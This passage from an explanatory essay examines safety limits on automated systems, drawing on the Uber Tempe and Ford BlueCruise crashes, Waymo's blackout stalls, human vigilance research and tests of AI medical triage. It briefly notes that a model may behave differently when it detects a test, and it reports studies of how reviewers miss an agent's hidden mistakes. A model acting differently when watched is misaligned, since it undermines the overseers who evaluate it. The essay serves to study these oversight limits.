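Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, object to using a small net reduction in deaths as the test for release. They imagine an automated fleet that is 10% safer than average only because every car has automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The fleet would pass a 10% test, even though people would be safer if humans drove the same cars. They also question the ethics of exposing today's road users to extra risk for the benefit of future ones. That objection applies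 most strongly to releasing cars that are still worse than human drivers, which Kalra and Groves did not propose in this comparison.

### What the formula leaves out

The break-even calculation needs a value for m, which developers rarely know. To show with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in N tasks, a tester must run about 3N tasks without seeing it. For the database agent, that means about 1.35 million tasks without a misdirected action. Testing cars for fatal crashes presents the same difficulty. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that demonstrating a car's reliability could take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions.

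More testing helps only if the tests resemble real use. Malicious users change their methods, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test. The chance of a misdirected action also varies widely between tasks, so Claude Mythos 5's record in AISI's security test is weak evidence of what it would do with a spreadsheet.

The formula also gives only an average, and harms are not always independent. Suppose each of 10,000 cars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash in a given month, so the fleet averages one crash a month. If the crashes are independent, nearly every month will bring between none and four. If they all come from one shared software fault, about one month in 10,000 will bring 10,000 crashes and the rest will bring none. The average is the same, but in the second case the fleet would very probably have no serious crashes in its first five years. Koopman and Widen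 warn of such shared failures, for example after a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights. A cluster of failures can also overwhelm the supervisors and fallbacks, which lowers c and raises the average itself.

The calculation is also harder to use when it multiplies a tiny chance by an enormous harm. If both values of M in the database example were 1,000 times larger, the break-even value of m would fall to 1 in 450 million. The choice would then depend almost entirely on a guess that nobody could check. Koopman (2024) wrote the product of a near-zero probability and a catastrophic consequence as "???".

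People may also refuse to trade some harms against others at all. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines automated cars that cut annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He doubts the public would accept this, and proposes separate minimum standards, so that doing better on one cannot make up for failing another. A car must be no worse than human drivers overall, must not substantially increase the danger to any identifiable group, and must obey the rules of the road except with good reason.

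Much of Koopman's argument concerns what the public will accept, which may differ from what would save the most people. If applied strictly, his standards would keep the imagined cars off the road, and 30,000 more people would die each year until someone fixed the cars. He acknowledges that meeting every standard may save fewer lives at first, and he expects developers to reduce deaths further once the public accepts the cars.

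## Vehicles that detect a hazard but are designed not to brake

Uber's car in Tempe failed in two ways within six seconds. For most of that time, its software could not predict the woman's path, a failure that better perception would have prevented. Once the software determined that the car would hit her, Uber's restriction on emergency braking kept the car from braking hard.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

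The car used radar, cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to find objects, classify them and predict where they would go. The NTSB reconstructed the sequence from the car's records:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
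| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around it |
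| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; alert sounds, gradual slowdown planned |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history (its earlier positions) and treated it as a new object, usually a stationary one. It therefore repeatedly lost the evidence that the woman was walking towards the car's lane.

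When a classification lasted a little longer, the software predicted that she would stay in the lane beside the car, because it also assumed that vehicles and bicycles travel along their lanes. It could predict that someone would cross in the middle of a block only after steadily tracking that person as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. Uber knew that people crossed there. It trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them.

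The software classified a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the one-second delay, which Uber called "action suppression", the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

If the hazard was still there after the delay, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. It had slowed to that speed mainly because it was due to turn right at the next junction.

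### What braking would have done

Suppose the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it recognised the emergency. It was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s, and its recorded speeds put it about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. Ignoring the time that brakes take to build force,

impact speed² = 19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3

This gives an impact speed of about 7.8 m/s, or 17 mph. The car would have had about a fifth of the energy it had at 39 mph.

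But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build. At the limit of 5 m/s³, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds. Even if it had started braking immediately, it would have hit at more than 30 mph. Under the looser limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit at a little over 20 mph. Police tests showed that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and braking at that rate from the start would have brought it almost to a standstill.

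The limits reinforced one another. Without the one-second delay, the car would still not have braked hard for a crash it could not avoid. Allowing it to brake hard for such a crash would have been nearly useless with the delay still in place, because only 0.2 seconds would have been left.

Volvo had also fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies told the NTSB this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

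After the crash, Volvo simulated its system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movements. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and it hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed in these simulations that the sensors worked ideally. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, ran a physical test with the same model of Volvo and a moving dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

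Uber later fixed the incompatibility by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo to decide which system's braking commands took priority. Volvo's emergency braking could then stay on.

The NTSB nonetheless determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency; the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs; and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The NTSB addressed the braking rules separately in its findings, where it said they increased the risk.

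### The two BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on American highways at more than 70 mph, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver to watch the road. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked, according to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

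In San Antonio, a Ford travelling at about 75 mph at night hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane and killed the Honda's driver. At that speed, the Honda would have been in clear view for about 12 seconds, and another driver had already changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford's driver was following directions on the car's screen to a charging station. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second in total.

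In Philadelphia, a Ford travelling at 72 mph through a 45 mph work zone hit a stopped Hyundai at 3:16 a.m. and pushed it into a stopped Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One had apparently pulled up to help the other. The NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit. A camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

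Two separate systems in these cars could have braked. One was adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and distance from the vehicle ahead. Ford had designed it so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those that the sensors had never registered as moving. Yet BlueCruise allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph, so a driver could be hands-free at speeds where cruise control would not slow for a stationary vehicle. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

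The other was automatic emergency braking, which had no such speed rule for vehicles but needed the highest level of confidence from the combined radar and camera data. Drivers could turn it off until the next time they started the car and still use BlueCruise. Both drivers had left it on, so this option did not cause either crash.

Ford told investigators it had adopted the 65 mph rule because of false alarms. The sensors could mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge support for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking would endanger the traffic behind. The risk of choosing the wrong target grows with speed, because the car has to identify objects from farther away. Ford also said it did not expect current radar and camera systems to detect a stationary vehicle with enough confidence to brake in conditions like these. It considered its approach to false detections consistent with the rest of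 the industry.

The NTSB agreed that the crashes were probably beyond what the cars' warning and emergency braking systems could handle. Leading safety organisations had tested such systems against stationary vehicles only at speeds up to about 50 mph.

The NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, likely from the navigation system. It attributed this to the driver relying too much on the automation and disengaging from driving. The crash also happened partly because the car's automation, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda. The Honda's position in the centre lane was another contributing factor. Its driver had been drinking heavily and may have stopped there because of impairment.

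The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's failure to respond because of alcohol impairment, which cannabis may have worsened, and distraction, likely from her phone. It linked the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. Her speed, about 27 mph over the limit, also contributed, as did Ford's poor integration of its speed-management feature with BlueCruise, which allowed excessive speed even in a work zone.

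The speed-management feature was optional, and even with it on, drivers could set a speed up to 20 mph above the speed limit. At 45 mph, the rule against slowing for stationary vehicles would not have applied, and the NTSB thought the emergency systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or lessen the crash. A stricter limit on the operating domain would therefore have made the limit on braking less dangerous.

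### Why engineers accept missed emergencies

Real emergencies are rare, so even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a car checks for an emergency a million times, and there is a real one in 100 of those checks. A detector that catches 99% of the real emergencies and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other checks will give 99 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms will be correct.

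The engineers could require stronger evidence before the car brakes, or they could improve its perception. The table compares the two, with invented figures for the stricter threshold:

| Detector | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99 | 1 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Original with a stricter threshold | 60 | 40 | 100 | 38% |
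| Better perception | 99 | 1 | 10 | 91% |

The stricter threshold prevents 900 false alarms but misses 39 more emergencies, because an action limit only trades one kind of error for the other. Better perception cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.001% without increasing the number of missed emergencies.

Rules based on time or speed involve the same trade-off. A one-second delay filters out hazards that disappear within a second, but a car going 43 mph travels 63 feet in that time. Ignoring stationary vehicles when driving at speeds above 65 mph prevents false braking for overpasses, but it also prevents braking for stopped cars.

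Braking on every alarm could reduce harm even with the original detector, which gives about ten false alarms for every emergency it catches. It would do so if a false stop does less than a tenth of the harm that braking prevents in a real emergency. That may well be true on a quiet street at 25 mph. On a crowded motorway, a false stop could cause a serious crash, and drivers who experience several may turn the system off.

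Braking too late to prevent a crash may still save someone's life. The NTSB calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary vehicle at about 39 mph if it began braking hard about 146 feet away. It cited research that put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph. Uber gave up this kind of benefit by ruling out braking that would only make a crash less severe.

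Engineers can also design a car to warn its driver on weaker evidence than it requires for braking, because a false warning usually does less harm than a false emergency stop. Ford's system did this, although in Philadelphia it requested the warning no more than 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's car sounded no alert until action suppression had ended.

The real base rate may be much lower than 1 in 10,000, especially if a car makes several checks a second. If one check in a million were a real emergency, the better detector's alarms would also be correct only about 9% of the time. Engineers may therefore need more than a modest improvement in perception to remove a limit safely.

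### Evidence from newer cars

If perception has improved, newer emergency braking systems should prevent more crashes. *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) examines this by comparing how often cars with and without automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead. The study is by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint project of carmakers and the US government, and uses data on 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 and police crash records from 16 states.

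To account for differences in how much the cars were driven, the researchers also counted how often other vehicles hit each group from behind. A car's own emergency braking should have little effect on that number. If cars without the system hit others 100 times for every 100 times they were hit, and cars with it hit others 50 times for every 100, the estimated reduction would be 50%.

Overall, emergency braking reduced these crashes by 49.1%. The reduction rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, a statistically significant increase. For crashes with fatal or serious injuries, the estimated reduction rose from 36.1% to 44.3%, but there were too few of these crashes to rule out chance.

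These results fit the idea that better perception helps, but they don't show how much of the gain came from perception. A carmaker could also prevent more crashes by letting its cars brake on weaker evidence, and PARTS did not measure false alarms. The researchers knew whether a car came with emergency braking, but not whether it was on when the car crashed. They also had few new cars without the system to compare against, so they adjusted the estimates for model years from 2020 onwards to avoid overstating its benefit.

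Results for pedestrians were much weaker. Emergency braking designed to detect them reduced frontal crashes that injured people outside vehicles by only 8.5%, and the study found no clear improvement over time. This figure covers many makes, speeds and situations, so it does not contradict Volvo's simulations of one crash, but it is a reason to be cautious about simulations that assume ideal sensors.

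Uber's changes after Tempe provide more direct evidence, though on a small scale. The company gradually shortened the one-second delay, then removed it, and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was now testing at no more than 25 mph, which may partly explain this. Uber also simulated the Tempe crash with software from September 2018, which recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross and braked in time. The rules for emergencies would have mattered much less, because the car would have started braking about three seconds before the original software recognised an emergency.

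### Competence failures and design decisions

Until 1.2 seconds before impact, the software in the Tempe crash failed mainly because it could not classify the woman reliably or predict her path. Its engineers had decided that it should discard tracking histories, but they wanted it to be able to predict where people would go.

From then on, the car had the information it needed, but a design decision stopped it from braking hard. Uber had also chosen to switch off Volvo's emergency braking and to rely on a single operator, having removed the second one about five months earlier. The car followed the braking rules its engineers had given it, so none of this was misalignment.

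The car's part in the Philadelphia crash was mostly a failure of competence. The Ford's camera identified no threat, and its combined radar and camera system registered the stopped Hyundai only 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale of zero to five. Full braking from that moment would have slowed the car by less than 9 mph, so removing the 65 mph rule would have made little difference unless the sensors had also improved. Ford, in its design, and the driver both chose to let the car travel that fast through a work zone.

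In the San Antonio crash, the module that should have recorded what the sensors detected saved no data, possibly because the car lost electrical power. The sensors may have missed the Honda, or they may have detected it with too little confidence to trigger emergency braking. At 75 mph, the cruise control would not have slowed for the Honda in either case.

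## Handing decisions back to people

The drivers in the Uber and BlueCruise crashes were all distracted, but even conscientious people tend to get worse at taking over from a machine the longer it works well without them.

### Why supervisors lose the ability to take over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper mainly about control rooms in industrial plants, gives the classic explanation. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to people. As the machine improves, those remaining tasks come up less often. A supervisor gets about 50 chances a year to practise taking over from a machine that fails once a week, but only one if it fails once a year.

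Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Automatic control can also compensate for a developing fault, hiding it until nobody can correct it.

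Skill fades more slowly. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas a novice overshoots and has to correct. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the novice. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than in ordinary operation. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants depended on skills their operators had learned by running plants manually, and that the next generation would never learn them.

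Even an alert and skilled person needs time to understand what is happening. Some of the operators Bainbridge described came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act within seconds decides with very little information. Bainbridge thought the response to failures that fast had to be automatic, and that engineers should not build the plant if they could not make the response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Uber's last-moment alert in Tempe was useless to anyone not already watching the road.

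Later researchers called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because the higher a tree stands, the farther it falls. The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked automated systems by how much of the work they took over. More automation was associated with better routine performance, with an average rank correlation of 0.51 (1 would be a perfect match). It was also associated with worse performance after the automation failed (−0.34) and with poorer awareness of the situation. These losses were most likely when the system not only analysed information but also chose what to do.

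Jamieson and Skraaning question the ranking method and doubt that the effect carries over to complex workplaces. Three of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, replied with a co-author in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation). They argue that the critics had not properly tested the effect. Few of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments involved professional operators doing complex work, so they are better evidence that the effect exists than of how large it would be in a real control room.

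### Checking a coding agent's work

People who supervise an AI agent often review its finished work rather than monitor it as it runs. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The researchers controlled the agent's output so that its code was correct in a third of the tasks, had a mistake that made the automatic checks fail in another third, and had a mistake that the checks missed in the rest. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

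They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden mistakes. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time was presumably spent on the repair.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a hidden mistake in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the task.

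Programming skill mattered too. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote everything. If this loss of skill is common, relying on agents will gradually make people worse at supervising them, but the experiment was too short to test this.

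Two-thirds of the agent's solutions contained a mistake, so participants had far more reason to be suspicious than someone whose agent is nearly always right. But they had no lasting stake in the code, and a team maintaining its own product might check more carefully. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the whole field, where most experiments use artificial checking tasks. Feedback may also help. After participants saw how their first three solutions had done, they fixed 51% of hidden mistakes, up from 28%, though some of that improvement could be practice. Approval prompts for software agents depend on the same kind of attention, but users usually don't get this feedback.

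### Recruiters with better and worse AI

If reliable machines make people careless, a designer might limit a machine's skill to keep its supervisor alert. The strongest evidence for this idea is Dell'Acqua's experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, and his main analysis left out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

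| AI assistance | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiter with it | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Perfect AI | 100% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The evidence that recruiters put in more effort with the weaker AI is fairly convincing. They spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than with the stronger one, although they did not open significantly more of the candidate's details. The evidence that they were also more accurate is much less convincing, because the gap was one percentage point and could easily be due to chance. On another measure, which also accounted for the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was borderline statistically significant.

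Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the stronger AI would have beaten both groups if the company had just followed its advice, and concludes that recruiters should not do simple prediction tasks like this one at all. Even recruiters with the perfect AI overruled it often enough to get about 15% of their decisions wrong. Collins also notes that Dell'Acqua described the stronger of the two imperfect systems as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and made "some". This difference in wording could have changed people's behaviour as much as the difference in accuracy did. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more optimistic about the results on time and effort.

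The experiment therefore supports weakening an AI only when a person makes the final decision, knows something the AI does not, and uses that knowledge when paying attention. Experienced recruiters came closest to meeting these conditions. They accounted for most of the benefit of the weaker AI, but did worse than inexperienced recruiters when both groups used the perfect AI.

Using a weaker AI to keep people attentive generalises poorly to safety systems, where failures have to be rare. The weaker AI was wrong a quarter of the time, and a car that missed a quarter of hazards would be unacceptable even if it kept its driver alert. A much smaller increase in failures might cause extra crashes without holding the driver's attention. Bainbridge had already warned against deliberately raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer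 assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer. She preferred that operators practise regularly, at the real controls or in a simulator, and thought the most reliable systems might need the most operator training.

### Partial automation on the road

With automatic emergency braking, the machine steps in when a driver misses a danger. Partial automation reverses these roles.

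Two American organisations funded by insurers, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) and its sister organisation, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), have each looked for a safety benefit from partial automation in Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017. HLDI used insurance claims. According to IIHS (2024), claims for damage to other people's property were 8% lower for Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking, and 13% lower for BMWs and Minis with these features. Partial automation brought no further significant reduction. But the claims data did not include the type of road, and many claims were for minor low-speed bumps, which partial automation could hardly have prevented.

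Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, used police records from 17 states to study the crashes that partial automation might prevent, mainly those on motorways and similar roads. Nissan Rogues with collision warning and emergency braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues with neither. Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer, or about a quarter fewer than those with warning and braking alone.

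Something else about the cars or their owners probably explains much of this apparent benefit, because the cars with partial automation did even better on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom use it. On those roads they had 43% fewer rear-end crashes than cars with warning and braking alone. Crashes in which the car left its lane showed a similar pattern. The gap in those crashes was widest in the dark, and Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have good headlights. Among the BMWs and Minis, partial automation made no significant difference to these crashes.

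Neither study could establish whether the system was on when a car crashed, and Cicchino had few crashes of cars with partial automation to analyse. The cars were also five to 11 years old when IIHS published the results in July 2024, so the results reveal little about the systems on sale in 2026. The studies do not show that partial automation made these cars more dangerous. The systems may have had little safety benefit, or inattentive drivers may have cancelled out a real one. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) also describes earlier findings on drivers' workload and glances away from the road as mixed.

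Some designs may keep drivers more involved. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports a survey of 1,260 owners. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver adjusted the steering, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering. After watching videos of a car passing a badly positioned trailer, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 40% to 48% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. These answers are self-reported, and people who buy different brands may differ in other ways. Ford's system in the survey was BlueCruise, and shared steering does not guarantee an attentive driver.

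### The San Francisco blackout

Driverless cars contact remote staff when they need help, so the staff do not have to watch an uneventful road. This avoids much of the vigilance problem, but it only works if enough staff are free to answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. But they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm the decision, a precaution from the company's early deployment, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation piled up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

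City officials described more serious consequences at a hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that more than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Because of the surge, Waymo was also slower to answer its hotline for emergency services.

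The confirmation check was an action limit with remote staff as the fallback. It could work for years and then fail within hours if requests began arriving faster than staff could handle them. Suppose there are 20 staff and each takes a minute per request, so they clear 1,200 an hour. If 600 requests arrive in an ordinary hour, hardly anyone waits. If a blackout raises this to 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 every hour.

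| Time since the blackout began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 2 hours | 600 | 30 minutes |
| 3 hours | 900 | 45 minutes |

If the power returns after three hours and requests fall back to 600 an hour, the staff will need another hour and a half to clear the backlog. If gridlock makes the scene more confusing and each request takes 90 seconds, the staff clear only 800 an hour and the backlog grows by 700 an hour. But if the cars can safely decide two-fifths of the cases themselves, only 900 requests arrive each hour, and 20 staff can handle them at their usual pace.

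Outsiders cannot do this calculation for the real fleet. Waymo (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide in February for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. At the San Francisco hearing, its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars. None of the seven companies Senator Edward Markey questioned disclosed how often remote staff have to help, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

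Koopman told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the incident an "operational management failure" and thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He also asked what would have happened in an earthquake. An earlier suspension would have kept more cars from getting stuck, but it would have helped less with those already waiting at a junction for permission to move.

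The order in which staff answer requests may matter as well as their number. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he speculates that sorting requests poorly could cause delays to spiral. He also points out that if the blackout had cut off all wireless communication, the cars could not have received any help.

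After the blackout, Waymo began updating its software across the fleet to give the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. The added information in effect loosened an action limit. Whether this makes the cars safer depends on how often remote staff had corrected the cars' decisions rather than simply confirmed them.

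After the update, Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes again on 4 July 2026, in the crowds and heavy traffic around San Francisco's fireworks. Better information about power cuts would not have helped a car surrounded by pedestrians. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for rules and wanted Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it". Waymo replied that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches and the Super Bowl.

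## Restricting what a medical triage assistant may ask and say

A medical triage assistant can fail when its designers or testers make it answer without asking any questions. Waymo's cars had the opposite problem in the San Francisco blackout, when they got stuck because they asked for confirmation before acting.

### Triage as a choice under uncertainty

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care, usually before anyone knows what is wrong. Under-triage can keep someone who is having a heart attack at home. Over-triage mostly wastes time and money, but in a crowded emergency department it can also delay treatment for a patient who is in danger.

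Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separate two judgements in every triage decision: how likely an emergency is, and how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Together these give a threshold. An assistant should send the patient to hospital when

chance of an emergency > U ÷ (U + M)

where U is the cost of an unnecessary visit and M is the cost of a missed emergency. If a missed emergency is ten times as bad, the threshold is 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the two errors are equally bad, it is 50%. No ratio is right everywhere, and a remote clinic may reasonably choose a different one from a crowded city hospital.

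Asking a question can improve a triage assistant's decisions more than adjusting its threshold for sending people to hospital. Suppose 100 people with diabetes report thirst and nausea, 20 of them are having an emergency, and a missed emergency is ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. If the assistant cannot ask anything, each person has a 20% chance of having an emergency as far as it can tell, so it should send all 100 to hospital, which means 80 unnecessary visits. If it can ask about blood sugar, suppose 40 people report a high reading, including 19 of the 20 having an emergency. Sending only those 40 leads to 21 unnecessary visits and one missed emergency, which together are as bad as 31 unnecessary visits.

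Models often fail to identify when they need to ask for more information. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on triage conversations with patients. Even with prompting, they identified on average only 34% of these cases, compared with 76% of the cases that needed urgent care.

A model can also avoid missing emergencies by treating too many cases as urgent. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies in one set of tests but chose the right level of urgency in only 46% of the 112 cases, mostly because it rated cases as more urgent than they were.

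### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers consumers' health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it for their paper *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. They presented each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to getting care or a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious".

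Three doctors set the correct answers on a four-level scale:

- A: stay at home and watch the symptoms
- B: book an appointment in the next few weeks
- C: get medical attention in the next day or two
- D: go straight to an emergency department

ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged 65% of the cases that patients could have monitored at home, mostly by one level.

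The 52% figure comes from only four vignettes, which produced 64 responses, 33 of which under-triaged the patient. The vignettes describe two patients, each with and without test results. One has a severe asthma attack, and the other has diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The asthma patient accounts for 28 of the 33 errors, so the figure mainly describes how ChatGPT Health handled that one patient. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, none of its 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

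Some of its explanations are still worrying. In the asthma case, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that breathing is failing, but discounted this partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Remarks from friends or relatives affected ChatGPT Health's recommendations when the right answer was uncertain. In vignettes where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency, it changed its recommendation in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The estimated odds ratio was 11.7, with a wide confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care. But 30 of the 32 changes that came with a remark stayed within the range the doctors accepted, and the remarks had no significant effect in the clear-cut cases.

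ChatGPT Health also had a banner linking to a suicide crisis line. For a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results. A safeguard like this depends on how well the system recognises when to use it.

The triage errors may have come as much from how the product weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals as from limited medical skill. Yamin and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, how likely an emergency was in each case, and separately asked what the patient should do. Its estimates ranked the cases well. When they told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it sent to hospital rose by roughly 50%, with no increase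 in unnecessary referrals. More medical knowledge would do little for an assistant that estimates risk well but sets too high a threshold for referral.

Priorities cannot fully explain the missed emergencies, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's estimates would allow at the same rate of false alarms. Yamin and colleagues could not examine the product, since the tested version is no longer available. They also found that telling a model which error is worse changes its threshold only if the model is capable enough. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly changed their thresholds. A company that switches off reasoning to save money may therefore also lose control over its assistant's priorities.

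### Testing the test's restrictions

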